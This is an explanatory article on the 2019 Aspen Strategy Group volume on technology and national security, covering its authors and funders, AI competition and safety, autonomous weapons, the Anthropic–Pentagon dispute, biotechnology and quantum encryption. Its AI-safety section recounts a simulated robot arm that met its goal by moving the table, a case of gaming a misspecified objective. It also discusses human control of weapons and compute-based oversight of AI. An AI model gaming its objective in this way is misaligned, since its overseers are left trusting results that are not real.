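# Technology and National Security: Maintaining America's Edge (Aspen Strategy Group, 2019)

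## How the volume was made, who wrote it and how it was received

*Technology and National Security* is a 2019 collection of policy papers on how new technology affects American power, above all in competition with China and Russia. It contains an introduction, a lecture by former defense secretary Ash Carter and ten chapters on subjects from artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology to jobs, online disinformation and Chinese industrial policy. Leah Bitounis and Jonathon Price edited it for the Aspen Strategy Group, a bipartisan group of American foreign-policy and security figures. The Aspen Institute runs the group, which meets each summer in Colorado to discuss one theme.

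### The group and its method

The Aspen Strategy Group grew out of an annual meeting on nuclear arms control that Paul Doty started at the Aspen Institute in 1971 (Aspen Strategy Group, *About ASG*). Joseph Nye, the Harvard political scientist who helped to found the present group, writes in *The Origins and Culture of the Aspen Strategy Group* (2022) that the Ford and Rockefeller foundations stopped financing Doty's consortium of university researchers in the early 1980s. A Rockefeller program officer indicated that the foundation might still support a group that was less academic, more bipartisan and closer to policy. Nye and his colleagues recruited two co-chairs whom both parties respected: Brent Scowcroft, who had been Gerald Ford's national security advisor, and William Perry, who had been a senior Pentagon official under Jimmy Carter. The members first met in August 1984, when they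 argued about the vulnerability of missile silos and Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield.

The group's method has stayed much the same. It commissions papers on the year's theme, debates them in private with the authors present, and publishes the revised versions. Journalists may attend under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not name the speaker without permission. The book is arguably a by-product, since Nye saw the group's main product as "having key policy people listen and take arguments seriously". He counted it a success when a member announced that they had changed their mind.

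In August 2018 the members and their guests spent three days on technology. Carter, who then directed the Belfer Center at Harvard, opened his lecture by saying that he had urged the group's leaders to choose the subject. The people he wanted to reach were members of the group, including three sitting senators (Dianne Feinstein, Jack Reed and Dan Sullivan) and Christian Brose, the staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee.

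The book's Goodreads blurb describes the chapters as papers "commissioned for the 2018 Aspen Strategy Group Summer Workshop". In the acknowledgements, Bitounis and Price thank the authors for coming to Aspen, having their ideas challenged and editing their papers accordingly. At least two papers changed after the August workshop. Penny Pritzker and Edward Alden cite a September 2018 report on what new tariffs had cost Ford, and Laura Rosenberger discusses an October 4 indictment of Russian intelligence officers.

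In a footnote, Jason Matheny describes his chapter as a talk, "largely unedited and thus containing all the mistakes of the original". Carter's contribution is also the text of a speech. Neither should be relied on as much as a finished research paper, and Matheny gives no sources for his many figures.

Because the sessions were private, readers also learn little about the debate in them. The introduction mentions that "some of our participants" want the defense budget to change, but it doesn't identify them or record who disagreed and why. Readers can see disagreement only where chapters differ from one another.

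| Author | Post in 2018 | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Nye, Condoleezza Rice, Nicholas Burns | Harvard; Hoover Institution, Stanford; Harvard | Introduction |
| Ash Carter | Director, Belfer Center, Harvard | Lecture on steering disruptive technology toward public good |
| Jason Matheny | Former director of IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research organization | Biotechnology, small satellites, quantum computers, cognitive enhancement |
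| Jack Clark | Policy director, OpenAI | AI and relations between countries |
| Diana Farrell | President, JPMorgan Chase Institute | Technology and the future of work |
| Penny Pritzker, Edward Alden | Chairman, PSP Partners; senior fellow, Council on Foreign Relations | Workers, trade, immigration and competitiveness |
| John Dowdy, Chandru Krishnamurthy | Senior partners, McKinsey & Company | AI and warfare |
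| Eric Rosenbach, Katherine Mansted | Co-director and fellow, Belfer Center, Harvard | Democracy and information operations |
| Laura Rosenberger | Director, Alliance for Securing Democracy, German Marshall Fund | Countering online manipulation |
| Jared Cohen | Chief executive, Jigsaw (part of Alphabet) | Hybrid warfare and disinformation |
| John Deutch | Professor, MIT | China's innovation policy |
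| Walter Isaacson | Professor, Tulane University | History of American innovation |

Many of the contributors had close professional ties. Carter, Deutch, Farrell and Pritzker were members of the group, and five of the seventeen contributors worked at Harvard's Kennedy School. Rosenbach had been Carter's chief of staff at the Pentagon. These ties brought in people who knew how the government buys weapons and responds to attacks, but also meant that former officials were often recommending more of what they had tried in office. For instance, the introduction's proposal for a talent exchange between the Pentagon and technology firms follows one Carter made as defense secretary in 2016.

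### Three conclusions

Burns, Nye and Rice (2019), in *Introduction*, describe a central dilemma in which the government needs important technologies to compete with China and other adversaries, but private companies and research labs now develop most of them. They draw three conclusions from the three days of debate.

The first is that the United States must modernize its defense. They want the Pentagon to move away from expensive crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles toward large numbers of smaller systems that are unmanned, expendable and as autonomous as possible. They also want it to buy commercial technology without waiting years and to recruit far more technical specialists. They are more tentative about keeping a human in the loop, which requires a person to approve a machine's action, such as firing a weapon, before it happens. They call this "a more nuanced debate", note that the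 military already fields highly autonomous systems, and leave the question for further discussion.

The three authors' only evidence that the Pentagon has its priorities wrong is their claim that less than 1 percent of the defense budget goes to "science and technology research". They don't cite a source or define the term. The Senate approved a defense budget of nearly $716 billion in June 2018, and 1 percent of that is about $7 billion. Yet a few pages later Carter puts the Pentagon's research and development at some $80 billion a year, which is about 11 percent of that budget.

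Both figures can be correct only if "science and technology" is much narrower than research and development, as it is in Pentagon budgeting. The term covers basic research, applied research and early technology development, but not the far larger sums spent on designing and testing particular weapons. Even this narrower category was roughly 2 percent of the budget at the time. "Less than 1 percent" would fit basic research alone. The complaint about priorities may still be fair, but anyone who reads that figure as the Pentagon's total spending on research and development will underestimate it by a factor of more than ten.

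The authors next conclude that the country must prepare for cyber and information warfare of the kind Russia waged around the 2016 election. They ask for a cyber strategy that includes rules of engagement for attack and plans for defending critical infrastructure. They also want the United States to declare publicly how it would respond to attacks, so that potential attackers know what to expect. They argue that Washington should presume that whatever it develops will eventually reach weaker states, non-state groups and even individuals. Any technical lead would then be temporary, which makes resilience at home more important.

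Much of this part concerns allies. NATO's founding treaty obliges members to maintain their capacity to resist armed attack (Article III) and treats an attack on one as an attack on all (Article V). This part argues that the Article III duty should cover cyberattacks and hybrid warfare. It also raises the question of at what point a cyberattack should trigger Article V, but does not propose a threshold. Finally, it calls for a long-term American plan for AI and cyber technology in response to Made in China 2025, China's industrial plan to lead in advanced industries.

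The last topic is the innovation triangle, the volume's name for the alliance of government, universities and private companies behind American technology since the Second World War. The authors argue that the United States has no shortage of innovation, but that collaboration has failed because Washington and Silicon Valley distrust each other. They propose repairing that relationship, raising federal research funding (they do not say by how much) and writing a national strategy in which all three partners have a say. They also include worker retraining under this topic, arguing that automation threatens civil society as well as incomes.

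The introduction is milder than the chapters it summarizes and leaves out some of the book's most contestable ideas. Pritzker and Alden attack the Trump administration by name for its tariffs and its limits on skilled immigration, but the introduction mentions neither trade policy nor immigration. It also omits Clark's main proposal, that Washington develop AI safety techniques and share them with other governments, including those opposed to the United States. These omissions may be because the introduction was written on behalf of a bipartisan group.

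### Who paid

The acknowledgements list McKinsey & Company and the JPMorgan Chase Institute among the group's funders. Two McKinsey partners wrote the chapter on warfare, and the Institute's president wrote the one on work. Another funder was the family foundation of Margot and Thomas Pritzker. Thomas Pritzker was a member of the group and is a cousin of Penny Pritzker, who co-wrote the chapter on competitiveness.

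None of this shows that a funder paid for a chapter or shaped its argument. The acknowledgements concern support for the group's work in general and do not tie any gift to a particular paper. Under the Aspen Institute's *Statement of Standards* (2015), which the Institute revised in 2021, it keeps editorial control of its publications, and funders may not dictate or veto the content or participants of its events. Outsiders cannot see how the Institute applies these rules. The Aspen Strategy Group's *Conflict of Interest Policy* deals with the group's staff, which did not include these authors.

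According to the biographies in the volume, Dowdy had worked on more than 100 defense and security projects in eight countries for McKinsey, and Krishnamurthy led the firm's American defense business. Their chapter calls for faster reform of military procurement and a closer partnership between government and private firms, changes that a consultancy in that market could expect to profit from. Few people know the subject better, and they may well be right, but they have a stake in what they recommend, and the chapter relies partly on McKinsey's own research.

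Farrell's case is different because she relies on her institute's records of household income and online platform work, and few others had comparable data. She also reports volatile family incomes, thin savings and falling pay for drivers on transport platforms, which do little to make a bank look good. The book prints each author's employer under the author's name, so readers can match authors to funders, but only by checking the acknowledgements.

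### Launch and reception

According to the Aspen Strategy Group's *Technology and National Security* (2019) notice, the group released the book on February 7, 2019. It planned a launch event with two discussions, one on China's rising technological capabilities and one on collaboration between universities, companies and the government. The invitation listed eleven speakers. Burns, Nye, Carter and Clark had written for the book. The others included former Pentagon official Michèle Flournoy, journalist David Ignatius, and Brose. Eight of the eleven were on the group's 2018 roster, so the event was largely a continuation of the summer's conversation in front of an audience. Neither panel's theme was disinformation or the future of work, although those subjects fill half of the book's ten chapters.

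No independent review of the volume has turned up.

Several contributors later held posts with influence over policy on AI or China. Matheny became the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He then led White House policy on technology and national security before taking over RAND, the research organization, in July 2022, according to the 21st Century China Center's *Jason Matheny* profile. He was still RAND's president in April 2026 (RAND, 2026). Burns served as US ambassador to China, and the Aspen Security Forum (2025) lists him as a Harvard professor and co-chair of the Aspen Strategy Group. Clark left OpenAI and in 2021 co-founded Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Rosenberger joined the National Security Council as senior director for China and Taiwan, and in 2023 became chair of the American Institute in Taiwan, which handles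 unofficial US relations with the island.

The book can't be credited with these careers. Before it appeared, Matheny had run IARPA and co-led the White House's 2016 plan for AI research. Congress had also put him on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, according to his biography at ARLIS, a University of Maryland research laboratory. The group invites people who are already rising or established, which is why its members and guests include people with careers like these.

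The group commissioned papers on China for its next summer meeting and also published those, according to the Aspen Institute's *How to Meet the China Challenge*. It returned to technology in 2023 with a workshop on rapid technological change and American security strategy. It published a short set of essays online and collected articles that participants had placed in newspapers and journals, saying it wanted to reach a broader audience. A year earlier, Nye had named weak outreach as one of the group's deficiencies. Both he and Matheny contributed. Matheny, who had left AI to Clark's chapter in 2018, wrote in *The Washington Post* in August 2023 about how to regulate powerful AI models.

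## Artificial intelligence as a race, a safety problem and a weapon

Jack Clark, then policy director of the AI company OpenAI, wrote the main chapter on AI in Bitounis and Price's volume. He wanted the United States to develop methods for making AI reliable and to give many of them away, even to its rivals. Other contributors wanted the country to win an AI race. They also disagreed with him about what makes AI improve, and the volume gives two incompatible accounts of how much a weapon may do without a person's approval.

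### Clark's case for sharing safety methods

Clark writes that in 2018 anyone with plenty of labeled examples and a large computer could fairly easily build a system that sorted data with more than 90 percent accuracy. He expected the next few years to bring machines that act. Google already had algorithms that read the sensors in its data centers and adjusted the equipment to save electricity. A mistake by a system that only classifies is one wrong label, but a system that acts changes the situation it must respond to next, so its mistakes can build on each other.

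His best evidence comes from his own company. OpenAI trained a simulated robot arm to push a hockey puck to a chosen point on a table. The graphs showed it succeeding, but video showed that the robot was moving the table. The researchers had defined the target as a point in space instead of a spot on the tabletop, so shifting the table with the puck on it counted as success. They fixed this by making the table weigh 200 tons. This works in a simulator, but nobody can do the same to every object a real robot might meet.

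Clark's opening story is much weaker. An intelligence agency trains a system to tell different countries' tanks apart in satellite images, and it fails completely in the field. The developers find that one country's tanks had all been photographed in snow and partial cloud, so the system had learned to recognize weather. Clark presents this as an old story that scientists tell each other, but treats its lessons as established.

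The tank story probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects decades of versions, which disagree about whose tanks they were, where the camera was and whether the detector had picked up on cloud, shadow or the film. The story most likely began at a talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s, when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested from the audience that a tank detector had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right. Systems do learn accidental features of their training data, but the essay argues that the legend exaggerates this danger and draws attention away from systems that pursue the wrong goal. The robot and the table are a small example of the wrong-goal problem, so Clark would have done better to open with them.

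Clark then argues that because a lead in AI is valuable, governments will want to use these systems before researchers can rule out such failures. A government that thinks it is in a "non-collaborative race" will cut corners on reliability. Clark asks what an "AI-Chernobyl" would look like and offers two precedents from ordinary malware. Stuxnet, built to sabotage Iranian enrichment facilities, spread to computers in other countries. NotPetya, which was thought to be a Russian attack on Ukraine, took down hospitals elsewhere and caused billions of dollars in damage.

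He therefore wants Washington to pay for research on safety and robustness and to share many of the results. This would bring the government closer to companies and universities, and give the United States something to work on with governments that oppose it. He hopes this cooperation would lead to rules for conflicts involving AI, and eventually to agreements with inspections like those for nuclear weapons.

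Clark says that almost any new AI algorithm has both military and civilian uses, and this must be true of many safety methods. A technique that makes a drone's target recognition more dependable helps whichever army owns the drone. But Clark does not say which methods Washington should keep to itself. He also says that AI is hard to track because it is software, but does not explain what the inspectors would examine.

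### Whether a race leaves room for cooperation

Penny Pritzker and Edward Alden describe AI and robotics as the "commanding heights" of the future economy, as important as steel, cars and aircraft were in the twentieth century. They conclude that the United States must not lose this technology race, and they call for a national AI strategy and more federal research.

Pritzker and Alden want Washington to feel that it is in a race, while Clark worries about what governments do when they feel that way. Their proposal is still compatible with Clark's plan in principle, because he also wants the United States to be first, at least in safety, and a country that is behind has fewer methods worth sharing. Washington and Moscow negotiated arms control while competing in almost everything else. But Pritzker and Alden don't discuss accidents or cooperation with China on safety, so they leave open how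 a government should race without taking the risks Clark describes.

Dealings between the two countries support Clark's worry more than his remedy. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. That November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The principle was important, but the agreement included no way to check compliance. In February 2025 China signed the declaration of the Paris AI summit and the United States did not. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and within days China proposed a new international organization for AI cooperation. Talk of a race seems to have made joint commitments harder, although these events don't show that either government deployed unreliable systems as a result.

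In late 2026 some American companies proposed limits of their own. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. The limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model captures patterns in text before its later training. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which Clark had since co-founded, published the company's own loss curve in reply in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He considered loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

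Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* goes further toward inspection. The company plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This resembles the verification Clark hoped for, except that the company invites the evaluators and can set the terms.

### Compute, data or algorithms

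Clark argues that compute, the amount of computation used to train or run an AI system, would matter more than data in the next phase of AI. Compute can partly replace data because developers can use it to generate artificial pictures of tanks or simulate a robot's surroundings. In a chapter on information operations, Eric Rosenbach and Katherine Mansted call the growing abundance of data the "primary driver" of advances in AI. If they are right, China has an advantage. Pritzker and Alden point to the data that its huge population generates, and Laura Rosenberger calls the country "a gold mine for AI development".

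These authors had systems such as facial recognition in mind. Facebook used billions of photographs that users had tagged to train its software to recognize faces, and a state with millions of cameras has an obvious advantage in that kind of work. The language models that later drove progress learned largely from text and computer code, much of it on the open internet. Records of what 1.4 billion people buy and where they walk are of little help to a model that writes software. Good data still mattered. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes a laboratory's loss curve as a sign of its skill in preparing data as well as in designing models.

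Clark's emphasis on compute was therefore the better guide, but his numbers were not. He cited an OpenAI analysis in which the compute used by major AI systems grew more than 300,000-fold in about six years. That is about 18 doublings, or one every four months. Clark thought new hardware would keep the trend going for the next few years, and he asked readers to imagine another 300,000-fold increase over six years.

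The largest system in OpenAI's analysis was AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program trained with roughly 1.6 × 10²³ operations. Another 300,000-fold increase would have meant training runs of about 5 × 10²⁸ operations by 2024. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest version of Llama 3.1, one of the biggest training runs that year. That is about 240 times AlphaGo Zero's total, or eight doublings instead of eighteen, and less than a thousandth of the projected amount. Chips improve much more slowly than Clark's trend, so laboratories could have sustained it only by raising spending almost as fast as compute.

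By 2026 the gap had widened further. Two more years at Clark's rate would give about 3 × 10³⁰ operations. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, 机器之心 reported. The other models may have used more, and companies usually keep these figures secret. But even a run of 10²⁸ operations, 100 times McCandlish's figure, would be about 1/300 of the projection.

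McCandlish attributes much of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms and not just to more compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group, estimates how much of the improvement came from software by comparing models' abilities with the compute used to train them. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that software was becoming about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, software alone would match a 300,000-fold increase in compute in about seven years. Clark may have been wrong about the size of the training runs but still roughly right about how quickly AI would advance.

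McCandlish stresses that compute is still an important foundation of AI research and development. His figures may not apply to other companies, since Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors do, as IT之家 notes.

The change does weaken the most practical way of verifying an agreement. Clark called AI hard to control because it is software, but it runs on chips, which governments can count and withhold. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that smaller training runs undermine treaties that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. If a dangerous model needs less compute, someone could train it on an unmonitored cluster. Anthropic has suggested that regulators lower one common threshold for oversight from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵, as IT之家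 also reports. That would cover more models for now, but better algorithms would make the new threshold less effective too.

### Ninety small ships for one destroyer

John Dowdy and Chandru Krishnamurthy, the McKinsey partners who wrote the chapter on warfare, expect AI to change the cost of fighting. An aircraft without a pilot needs no canopy or cockpit displays and can turn harder than a human body can bear. They estimate it could be about half the size of a crewed aircraft and a third of the cost.

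Dowdy and Krishnamurthy's most striking example is the Sea Hunter, an uncrewed US Navy vessel that cost $20 million. The navy could buy ninety Sea Hunters for the $1.8 billion price of a new Arleigh Burke-class destroyer, and they ask whether a destroyer could defend itself against nearly 100 of them. They predict swarms, in which many cheap machines coordinate an attack and the defender spends far more than the attacker. They note that one American ally had fired a $3 million missile at a $200 drone.

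The price comparison leaves out most of what a navy pays for. The paper concedes that a Sea Hunter is far less capable than a destroyer and that arming it would cost extra, but does not estimate how much. A destroyer carries at least ninety missile launch cells, a powerful radar and a crew that can make repairs at sea. Ninety Sea Hunters would need weapons, a way to find their targets, communications that an enemy couldn't easily jam, and people to maintain them.

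The paper's figures for running costs also weaken its case. It puts a Sea Hunter at $15,000 to $20,000 a day and a destroyer at $700,000, and calls this "transformational". But ninety Sea Hunters would cost $1.35 million to $1.8 million a day, roughly two to two and a half times as much as the one destroyer they are supposed to match.

The chapter's historical example is the attack on the USS *Cole* in 2000, when two suicide bombers brought a small boat full of explosives alongside. The *Cole* was refueling in a harbor, so the attack is weak evidence of how a destroyer would fare at sea when it expects trouble. Ukraine has since provided better evidence by sinking several Russian warships with explosive boats that cost a tiny fraction as much. The chapter was right that cheap craft could threaten expensive ships, but Ukrainian operators steered those boats remotely, so the threat did not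 require autonomous swarms.

### How much human judgment a weapon needs

Dowdy and Krishnamurthy support human control over weapons but expect it to come under intense pressure. Some defensive systems already fire without waiting for a person, because incoming missiles leave too little time. The navy's Phalanx gun, which entered service in 1980, is an early example. Swarms and hypersonic weapons would shorten the time further. An enemy could also jam the link between a weapon and its operator, forcing the weapon to act alone or become useless.

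They doubt that a ban would work, citing the Pope's failed ban of 1139 on using crossbows against Christians and the use of poison gas in the First World War despite earlier prohibitions. This history is selective, since governments agreed in 1995 to ban blinding laser weapons before they came into wide use, and most states have since given up chemical weapons by treaty. Their better argument is that AI is harder to define and regulate than a single type of weapon.

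They propose graduated autonomy, which the navy already used in some ship defenses. The most advanced systems have four settings. The first is manual, the next two automate parts of the work but need a person's permission to fire, and the last fires automatically at threats that fit set criteria. The captain can choose different settings for missiles and aircraft, and would use the automatic one only when attacks came too fast to consider individually. They argue that the captain remains accountable because the captain makes these choices in advance.

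This is a sensible way to defend a ship, but it is less reassuring as a general answer, because a swarm is designed to create the conditions in which the captain would switch to automatic. In the wars the authors predict, automatic operation could become normal rather than exceptional. They also acknowledge that such systems have mistakenly targeted allied and even commercial aircraft, sometimes with a human in the loop, and that officers tended to defer to the machine. A person who nearly always approves what the machine suggests adds little protection. The chapter ends with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first forbids a robot to injure a human being, which would rule out most of the weapons under discussion.

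In his lecture, Ash Carter describes human control as much firmer. He recalls issuing a Pentagon directive "back in 2013 or 2014" that requires a human to make the decision whenever a system uses or helps to use lethal force. He says there would be "no literal autonomy". His reason was accountability. He had imagined having to tell the press, after an airstrike killed women and children, that the machine had made a mistake.

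The directive, which Carter signed as deputy defense secretary in November 2012, does not say this. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", wording that Dowdy and Krishnamurthy quote elsewhere in the book. A commander could exercise such judgment by deciding where and when to switch on a weapon that then picks its own targets. The directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but it exempts some supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. The Pentagon reissued it in January 2023 and kept the phrase about appropriate judgment. The policy therefore restricts autonomous weapons but does not ban them, and Carter's account makes it sound much stricter than it is.

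### Google, Anthropic and the Pentagon

This matters for Carter's appeal to Google's employees. Google had a contract worth about $9 million for Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. In 2018, after employees objected, the company said it would end this work, and then said it would not allow its algorithms in weapons.

Carter asks the employees to reconsider. He first tells them that his directive governs the Pentagon, but he describes the directive incorrectly, which weakens the reassurance. He then asks who could steer the military better than people who understand the technology, and cites as a model the atomic scientists who later worked on arms control. Finally, he asks whether they are comfortable working for China's army, since he regards any work in China as available to it. He gives no example of Google's research reaching the Chinese military, and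 an employee could consistently object to helping either army.

Dowdy and Krishnamurthy suggest that the Pentagon and technology companies take a gentler approach and begin with uncontroversial tasks such as logistics and office work. They calculate that AI could automate nearly 40 percent of the tasks that defense personnel perform. But Maven, a small contract to sort images, still caused a revolt among Google employees. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

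Anthropic later moved closer to what Carter had recommended, signing a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 and trying to set limits as a contractor. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, a concern close to the one in Clark's chapter.

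The negotiations failed. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Donald Trump ordered the whole government to stop using its products. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one of the designations and blocked both orders. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that her ruling left the military free to choose another supplier.

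The government won the other case on September 25, when an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas accepted Hegseth's argument that an "overly constrained" model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. Clark had feared that governments would deploy AI before it was reliable enough, whereas the court treated the company's safety limits as a source of unreliability. The ruling left in place restrictions on the use of Claude by the military and by contractors working for the Pentagon. Anthropic said it might ask the full appeals court to review the decision.

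## Biotechnology, quantum computing and disinformation as threats

In his chapter of the Aspen Institute volume, Jason Matheny argues that biotechnology, small satellites, quantum computers and cognitive enhancement share three features with AI that make them hard for governments to handle. Companies fund most of the work and sell to large commercial markets, so officials don't direct it and don't always have access to it. The technologies have both civilian and military uses, and an inspector would struggle to tell a weapons program from ordinary research. They also change faster than governments can write policy or buy equipment.

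The last feature doesn't fit all of Matheny's examples. By his account, the price of reaching orbit had barely changed in sixty years. The largest quantum computers had grown from 7 qubits to 72 since 2001, or one doubling every five years. Biotechnology fits much better, and it alarms him most.

### Is biological attack cheaper than defense?

Matheny writes that in fifteen years the cost of reading a human genome fell 200,000-fold and the cost of writing genetic sequences fell 1,000-fold. He considers biology powerful because organisms copy themselves, which turns a small arsenal into a large one, and because natural selection spreads useful traits. Engineers can now steer both processes. A gene drive spreads a trait through a species even when the trait harms that species. It could stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria or honeybees from pollinating crops.

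His main worry is offense dominance, where an extra dollar spent on attack achieves more than an extra dollar spent on defense. If this is true of biology, publishing research on how to make viruses more dangerous helps attackers more than defenders. As evidence, he notes that in 2016 scientists synthesized a close relative of the smallpox virus for $100,000, while a new vaccine costs over $1 billion to develop. He calls this a 10,000-fold advantage for offense and concludes that "a single sophisticated misanthrope is capable of killing millions of people".

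These two sums don't measure what he needs, because the first paid for one laboratory project, while the second covers years of development and human trials. An attacker would also have to pay for skilled people, failed attempts and a way to spread the disease. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, yet its attempts to spread anthrax in 1993 killed nobody. For the defender, each extra dose is fairly cheap once a vaccine exists, and the United States already had enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population.

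The example is also odd because the money Matheny counts as the cost of offense was spent on defense. The virus was horsepox, which is not known to be dangerous to people, and a drug company funded the work because it wanted a better smallpox vaccine.

Comparing spending with lives lost or saved would be more useful. The US government gave Moderna about $955 million to develop its Covid-19 vaccine, very close to Matheny's figure. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that Covid vaccines prevented nearly 20 million deaths worldwide in their first year of use, so several vaccines at that price were well worth the money.

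The pandemic does support a different argument for offense dominance, based on how long it takes to deploy a defense. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of the virus's genome appearing online in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorize any vaccine until December. By then about 300,000 Americans had died. An attacker who released a deadlier virus would have the same head start.

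In May 2025 Donald Trump signed an order that paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more lethal or transmissible. The order also called for tighter rules on how companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, but the government missed the August deadline for those rules. That same month the health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop vaccines with mRNA, the technology Moderna had used. If Matheny is right about offense, restricting dangerous research makes sense, but cutting the fastest kind of vaccine development aggravates the defender's worst problem.

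Ash Carter worries about who will use biotechnology, though he says he has no particular expertise in biology. In his lecture he describes incubators in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where young founders could use millions of dollars' worth of equipment for free. He expects cheap platforms like these to attract venture capital and people who never absorbed the norms of research science, including the rules on human subjects that come with federal funding. He thinks this closely resembles the early years of the digital industry.

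Three months after the lecture, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited. He had trained at American universities and held a post at a Chinese one, so the first notorious case came from within the scientific research community. But Carter was right that there was a gap in oversight. Many American rules on risky experiments apply only to laboratories that receive federal money, and Trump's 2025 order asked officials for a strategy to cover the rest.

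### Satellites and cognitive enhancement

Matheny put the cost of launching a kilogram into low orbit at around $10,000 and expected reusable boosters to cut it by 10 to 50 percent. His estimate was already out of date. In 2018 SpaceX advertised a Falcon 9 launch for about $62 million, and the rocket could lift up to 22.8 metric tons, so a full load cost roughly $2,700 per kilogram. Matheny was right that orbits would become more crowded. By October 2025 SpaceX had launched more than 10,000 Starlink communications satellites. He also worried that satellites are fragile and expensive to replace, but an enemy gains little by destroying one satellite out of thousands.

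He was more cautious about cognitive enhancement. He saw little evidence that drugs improve healthy adults' thinking more than caffeine does, and thought genetic selection might eventually have the largest effect. He cited unnamed surveys in which Chinese parents were far more willing than Americans to choose embryos for intelligence. Yet by 2025 an American company, Nucleus Genomics, was offering couples predictions of their embryos' intelligence. These predictions are weak, and nothing like the "cognitive arms race" he imagined has appeared.

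### Quantum computers and encryption

Much of the encryption used online relies on the fact that a computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly but is extremely slow to recover them from the product. The best known attack on RSA-2048, a common system whose product has 617 digits, would take an ordinary computer about 2¹¹² operations, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026).

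In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a fast way for quantum computers to factor large numbers. His method can be illustrated with the number 15. When successive powers of 2 are divided by 15, the remainders are 2, 4, 8 and 1, and then they repeat, so the period is four. Raising 2 to half that period gives 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. For a 617-digit number, the period is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can find it efficiently by working on many powers at once, in superposition. A version of the method also breaks elliptic-curve encryption, which Matheny doesn't mention.

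Matheny was calm about the quantum threat to encryption because the machines were so poor. The largest had 72 physical qubits, all prone to error, and nobody had yet built a logical qubit, which spreads information over many physical ones so that the computer can catch mistakes. Cryptographers already had several kinds of quantum-resistant encryption, which runs on ordinary computers and should withstand a quantum attack. He expected governments and companies to deploy it widely well before large quantum computers arrived. The main remaining targets would be old messages that spies had intercepted and stored.

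He doubted that this would help the United States much, since it keeps most intercepted communications for only five years. But the 2014 law that sets this limit makes an exception for encrypted messages, the kind a quantum computer would be used to read. A quantum computer could also forge the digital signatures that show a software update is genuine, which would endanger any system that had not switched to quantum-resistant cryptography in time.

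Quantum hardware has improved a great deal since then. In December 2026, Quantinuum reported a fault-tolerant computation on logical qubits, with graphics chips decoding errors as it ran, according to Ur Rehman (2026) in *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation*. A week earlier, Hughes (2026) had reported a record-low failure rate of 0.0005 percent for the same processor, Helios, in *A new record in quantum error correction*. Rojas (2026) reports in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* that IBM and the University of Chicago ran a calculation on 70 logical qubits that ordinary computers could not practically reproduce.

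Rojas overstates the result by calling those 70 qubits error-corrected. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026) reports that the code detected errors and the researchers discarded the runs that contained them. Even then, they could guarantee a fidelity of only about 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect match with the intended result. Discarding bad runs works for a short calculation, but in a very long one almost every run would contain an error.

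Breaking RSA-2048 would take a very long quantum computation. *Quantum computers will not be that different* (2026) estimates that it would require about 130 qubits for computing, 1,200 for memory and a billion Toffoli gates (a basic three-qubit operation), with error rates below one in ten trillion. The lowest error rate recorded on Helios is five in a million. The IBM experiment used 468 T gates, which are simpler operations that engineers can combine to build a Toffoli gate.

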